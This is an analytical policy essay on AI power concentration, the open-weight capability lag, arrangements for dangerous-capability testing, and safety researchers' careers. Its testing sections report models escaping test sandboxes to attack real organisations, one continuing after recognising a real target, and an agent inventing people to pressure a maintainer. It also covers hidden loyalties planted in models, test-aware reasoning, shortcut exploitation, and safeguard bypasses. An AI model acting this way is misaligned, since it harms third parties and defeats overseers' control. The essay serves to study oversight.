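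They describe several ways it could happen. A head of government might staff the armed forces and civil service with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into its models. The models would pass their safety tests and follow their secret instructions later, once the army or the police were using them. A small group inside a lab or a government might keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers until it was strong enough to take over.

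Concentration matters differently in each case. Exclusive use of a system is less dangerous when several other organisations have comparable systems and can detect or resist an attack. Hidden loyalties do more damage if every ministry buys from the same supplier. But spreading frontier research would do little about a president who commands an army of obedient machines, because the machines could come from ten competing companies. Preventing that would require rules on how governments use AI and whose orders the machines follow.

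Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several parties, and that auditors check models for secret loyalties. People who favour concentration can point out that neither measure requires more labs, since a single project could let the legislature, the courts and independent experts use its best models while guarding the weights closely. They can also argue that one well-watched site is easier to oversee than a dozen companies, and that spreading powerful systems widely would give access to more people who might misuse them.

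A merged national project may be easier to guard, but the same government would probably run the site and appoint its overseers, so a would-be autocrat could take control with a single appointment. Keeping several organisations able to build frontier systems offers some protection if every other check fails. It also leads to more racing, and people who think an accident is likelier than a coup will not think the protection is worth that risk.

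Control over AI can also give a company economic power long before a coup is possible. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some of its product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers objected that the company was changing its model's behaviour without telling them, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make, though the company may have had good reasons to protect its work from copying. When only a few companies have the best research tools, they can influence who does research and on what, even without a government licence.

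### Who gains from the labs' proposals

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. Critics pointed out that their companies were leading the field. Aidan Gomez, founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, asked whether a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies should set safety standards for the world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said any lab that wanted to slow down could do so without permission. He sees requests for government intervention as requests for protection from competition.

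Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks warnings of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. He told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get their information through AI. Max von Thun, whose concern about conflicts of interest came up earlier, warned in Tom's Hardware against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". In the same article, Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the requests "very suspicious". The requests came as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting the American labs on price.

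Loke and von Thun both accept that the labs' safety concerns are genuine. The labs probably have mixed motives. The timing of their warnings reveals little about those motives, because price competition from China grew in the same months as models were breaking into real organisations. Hindustan Times concludes that the warnings have become louder as the risk has grown.

A lab's commercial motive is a good reason to give its testimony less weight. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence of the danger. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of who benefits from talking about it, and people with no product to protect give the same warning. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, told TVW that superintelligent AI built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". The critics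 also have interests, since Gomez's company competes with the labs he criticises and LeCun's former employer gave away the weights of its models.

A more useful question is who would bear the burden of each proposal. A lab that admits outside evaluators bears most of the burden itself, so self-interest does not explain the offer well. A slowdown across all frontier labs would cost them sales but also make the leader harder to overtake. Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would mostly hurt the labs' competitors and customers. Tom's Hardware cites a report from July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, normally fierce rivals, were both warning American policymakers about those models. Proposals that would mostly burden others need the strongest independent evidence.

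Sacks is right that a lab is free to slow down alone, but the racing problem gives it a reason not to. Amodei says that labs would at least need a waiver from competition law before they could slow down together, because the authorities might otherwise treat the agreement as illegal collusion. A waiver is reasonable, but a broad one would also permit the cartel von Thun fears. A narrow one could let labs agree on the pace of training and on safety spending while forbidding agreements on prices or customers. An outside body would have to check that the labs complied.

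### How long exclusivity lasts

All these arguments depend on a few labs being able to keep dangerous abilities to themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. In its earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

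Epoch combined many benchmarks into a single index of ability. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because every score is uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. This standard is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

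The gap may be even longer than six months. It averaged eight points on the index. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Labs also do not always release their best models, and the index cannot include a model with too few public results.

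For dangerous capabilities, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the lag in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a later estimate for GLM-5.3.

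| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026, generous standard | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, strict standard | General | 6 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

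AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A few months of exclusivity can still be valuable if defenders use them well. Suppose engineers with early access to a closed model repair half of the remaining serious flaws every three months (an assumed rate). After four months 40% of the flaws are left, and after seven months 20%, so the extra three months halve the number that attackers can use once an open model catches up. But publishing repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.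 Defenders therefore have to get updates to users quickly, as well as find the flaws.

A rule to concentrate frontier research that covers only the leading labs will delay its spread by months rather than years. The delay might be longer if those labs also stopped selling access to their best models, because rivals learn from them. Anthropic accuses some Chinese labs of collecting its models' answers on a large scale to train their own. But withholding access would also deprive ordinary users and independent researchers of the best systems, a much greater loss than closing a few labs.

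The case for restricting open weights is stronger for dangerous models than for open models in general. Once weights are published, the developer cannot recall them, ban a user or repair a safeguard, and anyone can remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but its testers got past this by asking again a few times. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

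A restriction on open weights only helps if it applies before release, and the strongest open-weight models that AISI and Epoch tested come from China. If only Western governments restricted open weights, criminals could still download a Chinese model, while researchers who obeyed the law would have fewer models to work with. AISI needs access to weights for some of its own safety research. A rule that restricted only models above a measured level of hacking ability would leave most open models available for study, but it would need China's agreement and would soon have to cover many models as the field advanced.

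The short lag also weakens part of the case for dispersal. If open-weight models are four months behind, no company has a lasting monopoly on what its public models can do, and customers who distrust one supplier have alternatives. This could change if AI speeds up the leader's research but not its rivals'. A lab with a four-month lead that began to progress twice as fast as everyone else would be 16 months ahead after a year. The public figures show no such widening of the lead so far, but they exclude models that labs keep internal. A group that wanted to misuse its lead would use those models, and outsiders do not know how far ahead they are.

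## Who should test models for dangerous capabilities

Outsiders can learn what a lab's unreleased models can do only if someone tests them and reports the results. Labs test their own models, and contractors, non-profits and government institutes also test some of them. In July 2026 a lab, a contractor and a government institute all discovered that models had attacked real people or organisations during their tests. The choice of tester therefore depends on who can contain a test as well as who can be trusted to report the results.

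### How a test works

Testers start with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what resources they would have. A threat model for hacking might describe a criminal gang with a few thousand dollars that wants to break into a small company's network. The testers then choose tasks that resemble the difficult parts of the crime. Many hacking tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information.

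Elicitation comes next, and its success depends heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this software the "harness". It gives the model tools, stores its notes and lets it retry failed steps, so a model may finish a long task that it never finishes with a simpler harness. Results also depend on how many tokens (fragments of text) the model can use. When AISI, the UK government's institute, raised the limit on a simulated attack from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI advises testers to present such a result as a lower bound.

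It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If each attempt costs $50 and independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying will spend $1,000 on average to succeed once, which the gang can afford. But a tester who makes only ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success, and might wrongly report that the model can't do the task.

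Testers usually measure a capability with the safeguards off, because safeguards can hide an ability that remains available to anyone who steals the model or bypasses them. These safeguards include classifiers, which are filters that companies add to their public models to block dangerous requests. Other tests leave the safeguards on and check how well they work. In one, AISI's experts found a single method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

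A raw score can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognises a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, which makes the correct answers less reassuring.

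Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI has judged that its Astra models may have a critical level of hacking ability, the top level in its framework, so it requires its strictest security for work on them. The comparison always involves some judgement, because practice networks differ from real ones. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over one simulated network on its own, but the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network.

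### Why testers need special access

People with an ordinary subscription can run many of the same tasks, but they can't easily tell whether a model can't do something or is refusing to. They also get the model only after its release, when a warning is less useful. A serious test requires earlier access, with the filters off and enough computing power for long attempts. To detect deliberate underperformance, testers need the model's full written reasoning, which METR and Apollo Research have used in their tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. Seeing the training data helps testers find out whether a model has memorised the answers.

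The same access makes the test hazardous. A hacking test removes the filters that would normally stop a capable agent, then gives it tools and tells it to attack something. The only remaining protection comes from the test environment and the people watching the run. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks its models made in 2026, but testers can't measure what a model is capable of while those safeguards are blocking it.

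### The tests that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

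The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the contractor's test environment was connected by mistake.

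In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, partly because it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as evidence of a staged environment. The research model, which was the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned that three unrelated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

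AISI's tests went wrong in a different way, because AISI had deliberately left the internet connected so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented it.

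Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a less reliable guide to the two models than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

Anthropic's review found a break-in about once in every 23,500 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions about once in every 12. The two counts do not measure quite the same thing, but the almost two-thousandfold difference suggests that how testers set up their tests matters much more than how many they run. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem to the agent that the task could not be solved within the intended limits. AISI had also not told the agents how they could use the internet. It had accepted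 the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

There is less agreement about how much the models are to blame. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following instructions and had been given false information. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The later view seems better supported. Opus 4.7 kept going after it found a real company's data, whereas a person told to break into a practice network would be expected to stop.

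### One contractor for several labs

The contractor in Anthropic's case was Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environments in which models from Meta and OpenAI went out of bounds in separate incidents. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta incident to the same fault as Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that, in its incident, a model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

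Sharing a contractor does not by itself make faults more common, so this argument against relying on few testers is weaker than it looks. If, for illustration, each contractor independently has a 10% chance of a serious fault in its test environment, three labs that share one contractor have a 10% chance of all being affected. If each lab uses a different contractor, the chance that at least one lab is affected is 27%, but the chance that all three are is only 0.1%. The expected number of affected labs is 0.3 either way.

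When labs share a testing contractor, its failures affect them at the same time, but one discovery can also protect them all. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI of its own incident two days later. Three separate contractors might have taken much longer to share what they knew, or kept quiet to avoid losing clients.

The larger weakness was that nobody else had checked whether the environment was isolated. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, so the fault lasted about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it, nor did the two victims Anthropic could reach. A lab could reduce this risk by having someone other than the contractor try to reach the internet from inside each environment before a test begins. That would probably help more than hiring a second contractor, which might make a similar mistake. AISI also had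 trouble, even though it did not use Irregular's environment.

Concentration also means that when something goes wrong, suspending one contractor's work interrupts testing at several labs. The table shows what stopped in the summer of 2026.

| Tester | What stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All hacking tests, from 23 July | In-house tests after a brief pause, outside tests by 31 August |
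| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Most by 31 August, with some still on hold |
| Irregular | The tests in which OpenAI's models reached the internet | No date in OpenAI's August account |
| AISI | All tests related to the incident, on 28 July | No date in its incident report |
| OpenAI | Many workloads involving Astra or hacking, including tests | As each moved to stricter security |

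Reuters reported that Anthropic's outside tests had resumed after stopping for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company used the occasion to repeat its call for slower frontier development. The training environments took longer to bring back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some needed a manual review and others an updated monitoring system. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the stricter environments first.

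If a lab stops testing its models but keeps training new ones, it will know less about each new model than about the last. Halting hazardous tests therefore makes most sense when the lab also delays releasing any model that still needs them.

### The comparison with virus research

Biologists have argued for more than a decade about experiments that create a hazard to study it. The best known involved H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* recounts how Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Fouchier called his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

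Both studies were gain-of-function research. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis et al., 2023) uses that term for any experiment that increases a pathogen's ability to cause disease. This includes a lot of routine laboratory work, so US advisers defined a narrower category, gain-of-function research "of concern", for research that could produce a pathogen very likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make them seriously ill.

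In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a review for proposals that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. A broader policy followed in May 2024. A year later President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* required officials to revise or replace that policy. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they did, and called for a strategy on research without federal funding.

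Schuerger and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) show why these rules are hard to write. They trained a program to find gain-of-function research and its opposite, loss-of-function research, which weakens a pathogen. It found about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022, and the team examined a sample of 488 by hand. They estimate that 29% of the papers contain both kinds of result. Researchers use the same techniques for both and often cannot predict which they will get, because they alter a gene to find out what it does. About a quarter of the papers concern vaccines, so a rule that restricts the techniques would also delay vaccine research.

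The same difficulty would arise with a rule against tests that "reveal dangerous capabilities". Testers do not know beforehand whether a model has such capabilities, and they use much the same tools to study its alignment. A workable rule would set the level of containment according to facts they do know beforehand, such as whether the filters are off, whether the environment has an internet connection and how able the previous model was. Schuerger and colleagues suggest similar rules for viruses, varying with the pathogen and the animals involved.

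Most of the virus research policies reviewed apply only to federally funded work. That gap would be much worse in AI, where private companies train nearly all the leading models and a condition on public grants would miss most hazardous tests.

Reviews can also delay research. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues had stopped work for up to six months while officials reviewed its risks. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so by the end of a six-month review of a hacking test, anyone might be able to download a model about as capable as the one waiting to be tested. Reviewers of AI tests would need to decide within days, or approve a test environment once for many tests.

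The comparison with virology has a more basic problem. A virologist who makes bird flu more transmissible creates a hazard that might never have existed, so cancelling the experiment prevents the hazard. In a capability test, the lab has already trained the model, usually to sell it, so cancelling the test leaves the model just as capable. The comparison fits better when researchers build a model organism or fine-tune a model to make it more dangerous.

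The benefit is also more direct in AI than in virology. Marc Lipsitch, who estimated the risk of laboratory accidents in the dispute with Fouchier, doubts that the mutations found in a laboratory will be the ones that appear in nature. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, replies that researchers learned from those mutations which viral protein to watch, and that viruses with those changes now get priority for vaccine development. AI testers can mostly avoid this argument because they examine the same model that customers will use.

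Because models are software, people can run many copies at once, so a single error in a test environment can affect hundreds of agents. But for the same reason, testers can stop every copy they control. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, whereas no one could stop a virus that quickly once it had infected a laboratory worker. Testers would lose this advantage if an agent copied its own weights to a computer outside their control. Anthropic says Claude did not do that in any of its three incidents.

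### Labs testing their own models

Labs have the best access to their own models and can test them repeatedly during training. They do not have to send a model elsewhere, which limits the number of sites where someone could steal it. Staff who know how a model was trained are also more likely to get its best performance, provided they want to.

However, the people who decide what to do about a bad result work for the company that would lose money from it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, with no one from outside the company taking part. OpenAI itself argues that outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation", the risk that a lab finds what it hopes to find.

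The July incidents are evidence both for and against in-house testing. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, which no outsider could have done, and told the victims. But it searched only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its own checks had missed the problem before release. Outsiders also depend on the company to say how much went wrong. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court has yet to test that claim.

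### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't sell models, so it has no commercial reason to overlook a bad result. It can also employ people with security clearances, which matters for weapons tests because the correct answers may be secret. Companies let AISI switch off their filters, which few outsiders are allowed to do.

The British institute's weakness is that it needs a company's permission to test its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. A company that dislikes an institute's findings could give it less time to test the next model, or give it an earlier version. A law could require access, but the company would still know much more about the model than the institute did.

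Governments also have their own interests. One that wants to use AI for espionage might prefer to keep quiet about a model's hacking ability, and one promoting its national AI industry may not welcome an alarming report. AISI handled the July case well. It published a detailed account of its mistakes about a week after discovering them and planned to have METR review the incident independently. An institute that both runs hazardous tests and advises on safety should always have someone else investigate its accidents.

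### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access inside an AI company as an employee. The arrangement appeals to people who want independent scrutiny but do not want the most dangerous models to leave the company.

OpenAI tried outside review on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had to use company computers that stayed on the premises, and someone from OpenAI accompanied them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information,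 and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was originally planned to take two days on site. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice because the first set of data was too limited. They evidently needed more access than either side had expected.

In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour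 in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system again. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine what happens inside models during training.

These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Those grounds are broad enough to cover most of what a lab might want to hide, so Apollo's right to point out gaps is very important.

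Evaluators still have far less access than an employee. They must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with anyone other than approved staff, and none of them can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

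In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He also questions whether Goodfire is an independent assessor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the work look like a service contract. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

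Companies have reason to limit evaluators' access, since an evaluator who learns how a lab trains its models could later work for a rival. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules are a better solution than keeping evaluators away from employees, because people who work on a system every day often know which questions to ask. An evaluator who has to request each interview through the company may also never hear from a worried employee.

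None of the four assessments mainly measures whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyber attack. OpenAI says the first phase concentrates on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. To test for those dangerous capabilities, the company still depends on its own tests and on institutes and contractors that work with it separately. Embedded evaluators could check that work by reading the raw results and choosing a few tests to repeat, without setting up a hazardous test site of their own.

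### Legal protection for independent testers

The last arrangement lets people test public models without the developer's invitation. But an independent researcher who looks for ways around a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service. The developer could close the researcher's account, and in some cases might take legal action. Even the possibility of legal action may discourage people with little money from publishing a result that embarrasses the developer.

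*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. To stop criminals from claiming to be researchers, a trusted body such as a university could decide who qualifies. The proposal resembles the protection that many software companies already offer to people who report security flaws.

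This is the cheapest way to bring in testers with different methods, and it spreads the work without creating more copies of a dangerous model. It suits tests of bias, privacy and safeguards on models that anyone can already use. But a developer's promise cannot protect a researcher whose agent attacks someone else, because only the person attacked could have given permission. It also doesn't give researchers access to an unreleased model with its filters off. It therefore complements the other arrangements but can't replace them, and labs have little reason to refuse it.

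### Restricted access to hacking models

Some companies now release a model's most dangerous functions only to selected users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies that would use it to repair their own systems, including the partners Ball named. AISI was also able to test it. According to a September 2026 Axios report, OpenAI limits the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

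These programmes mainly serve defenders, but they also produce evidence that no laboratory test could, because users try the model on real, complicated systems with the owners' permission. A bank's security team, for example, can find out whether the model gets past active defenders, which AISI's simulated networks lacked.

But a bank has little reason to publish what it learns about weaknesses in its own network. The developer also chooses who takes part, so a researcher who has criticised it may find it hard to get access. Smaller organisations, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain public software, may lack the staff to use the model even if they are invited. Every additional user also increases the chance that someone will misuse their access or lose control of an account.

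A fairer system would reserve some places for testers the developer did not choose. A government institute or a panel of universities could select them, much as Longpre and colleagues suggest for public models. The testers would work on the developer's servers, so the model weights would stay there. The developer could refuse an applicant on security grounds, but it would have to explain why to the body that selected the applicant.

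## Whether safety-minded researchers should take capabilities jobs

Outside evaluators depend partly on lab employees who are willing to share their concerns, so it matters whether frontier labs employ such people. Some people who fear advanced AI take jobs at these labs, including in frontier capabilities research, because they hope to make the labs more careful. Others think anyone with such fears should refuse or quit such work. For years this was mostly a question for people planning their careers, but it became a public dispute in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and millions of people read his reasons.

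### Reasons to join

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* shows how widely informed people differed before the dispute became public. The organisation, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, asked 22 people whether someone who hopes to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. It had chosen the 22 for their range of views, so the collection is more useful for its arguments than as a poll.

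One argument for taking these jobs is that labs are good places to learn. An expert in the collection thinks the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than their capabilities work does harm, even if capabilities research is fairly harmful overall. The same expert advises applicants to ask about the safety team, because a lab will often let new employees shift their role towards safety.

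Labs also have the strongest models. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), Anthropic justified its existence partly by arguing that some safety problems appear only in highly capable models and that researchers need such models to study them. One of the experts agrees that new capabilities make some alignment experiments possible, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. But the expert notes that a lot of alignment research, including theory and interpretability, does not need the most capable models.

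Safety-minded researchers might also take capabilities jobs to influence the lab. In a comment on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, one reader argues that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge, so a lab where someone keeps making a persuasive case for caution will become more cautious. The commenter thinks capabilities staff may have more influence than safety staff, because they see more of what the lab is building and colleagues find it harder to dismiss concerns from an engineer than from someone employed to raise them.

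People can accept these arguments without approving of the industry. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of its models, he wrote that companies like it were building technology that might destroy humanity's future.

The benefits of joining come at different stages of a career, which weakens the case for it. Employees learn the most in junior roles, when they have little say in what the lab does. As they become more senior, they gain more say but have less left to learn, and they probably contribute much more to capabilities. One of 80,000 Hours' experts would support taking a junior capabilities role for the skills or a very senior one for the influence, but would advise against taking a junior role to lobby colleagues. Another warns that some senior jobs, such as raising money or creating excitement about a lab's results, increase capabilities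 a great deal and teach little useful for safety.

### Reasons to refuse

The most direct objection is that capabilities work shortens the time left for safety research. Another expert imagines that disaster would come five years after the invention of human-level AI, and that a certain safety problem would take 20 years to solve without such an AI to study, or ten years with one. Researchers could do half the work in the five years after the invention, so they would have to start ten years before it to do the other half. The expert concludes that people should avoid advancing capabilities, or at least do so in private if alignment research requires it.

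Ellen also objects to safety jobs at the labs. He thinks safety staff help labs recruit idealistic engineers, win over politicians and reassure customers. Their research can also make products easier to sell, and colleagues who hear about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it. He blames 80,000 Hours for listing lab jobs, including IT support and prompt engineering, as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Readers can go straight from the listing to the application without seeing the organisation's warnings about the labs.

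80,000 Hours replied that a lab job, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers, but it removed one of the listings Ellen had complained about. Ellen's suggestion that it link to its warnings beside every lab job seems sensible whoever is right about the jobs. It is less clear that a lab would lose credibility if its safety researchers left. Much of the ordinary work of training a chatbot, such as stopping it from flattering users, can look like alignment research to a politician, and most of the people doing it would stay.

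Working at a lab may also change what a person believes. One of 80,000 Hours' experts has noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects this is largely due to wishful thinking and conformity. Another would not be surprised if someone joined to learn, made friends there, grew fond of the technology and eventually decided that the risk was exaggerated, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. These experts recommend keeping friends who worry about AI and spending part of a career elsewhere. But people may also change their minds for good reasons, since insiders learn things about the technology that outsiders don't know.

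Finally, an employer can change a researcher's job. Ellen points out that DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, and that a researcher who refuses a new assignment risks dismissal. Ellen had also heard third-hand, but could not confirm, that managers were moving some of DeepMind's safety researchers onto Google's Gemini models. A lab could address this concern by promising in the contract not to reassign safety staff to capabilities work without their consent.

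What researchers work on may matter more than which lab employs them. One expert in *Anonymous advice* is most concerned about research that removes obstacles to human-level AI, especially by making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. The expert would avoid such work unless it clearly helps alignment or the lab is careful about how it uses and discloses the results. Student projects hardly matter by this standard, because most have no effect on the field. Another expert mainly objects to publishing capabilities research and to attracting more people and money into AI, and would accept a job at a company that does neither and does not work at the frontier.

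### Would someone else do the job anyway?

Many people defend working in capabilities by saying that the lab would otherwise hire someone else. One reader made this argument in reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which urges lab employees to quit. The reader, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, thinks humanity has a better chance if a worried employee stays, because a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger.

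Suppose a lab chooses between a candidate who would produce 100 units of capabilities research and a runner-up who would produce 90. If the candidate accepts and the runner-up goes to work outside AI, the candidate's net contribution to capabilities research is only 10 units, or 10% of their output.

That figure depends on what the runner-up does next and on how quickly the lab could have filled the post. The general rule is

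net contribution = candidate's output − runner-up's output in this job + what the runner-up adds elsewhere in the field

| Situation | Candidate's net contribution |
|---|---|
| The runner-up leaves AI | 10% |
| The lab would have needed six months to find the runner-up, and the candidate stays two years | 33% |
| There was an even chance that the post would have stayed empty | 55% |
| The runner-up fills a vacancy at a rival lab and is just as productive there | 100% |

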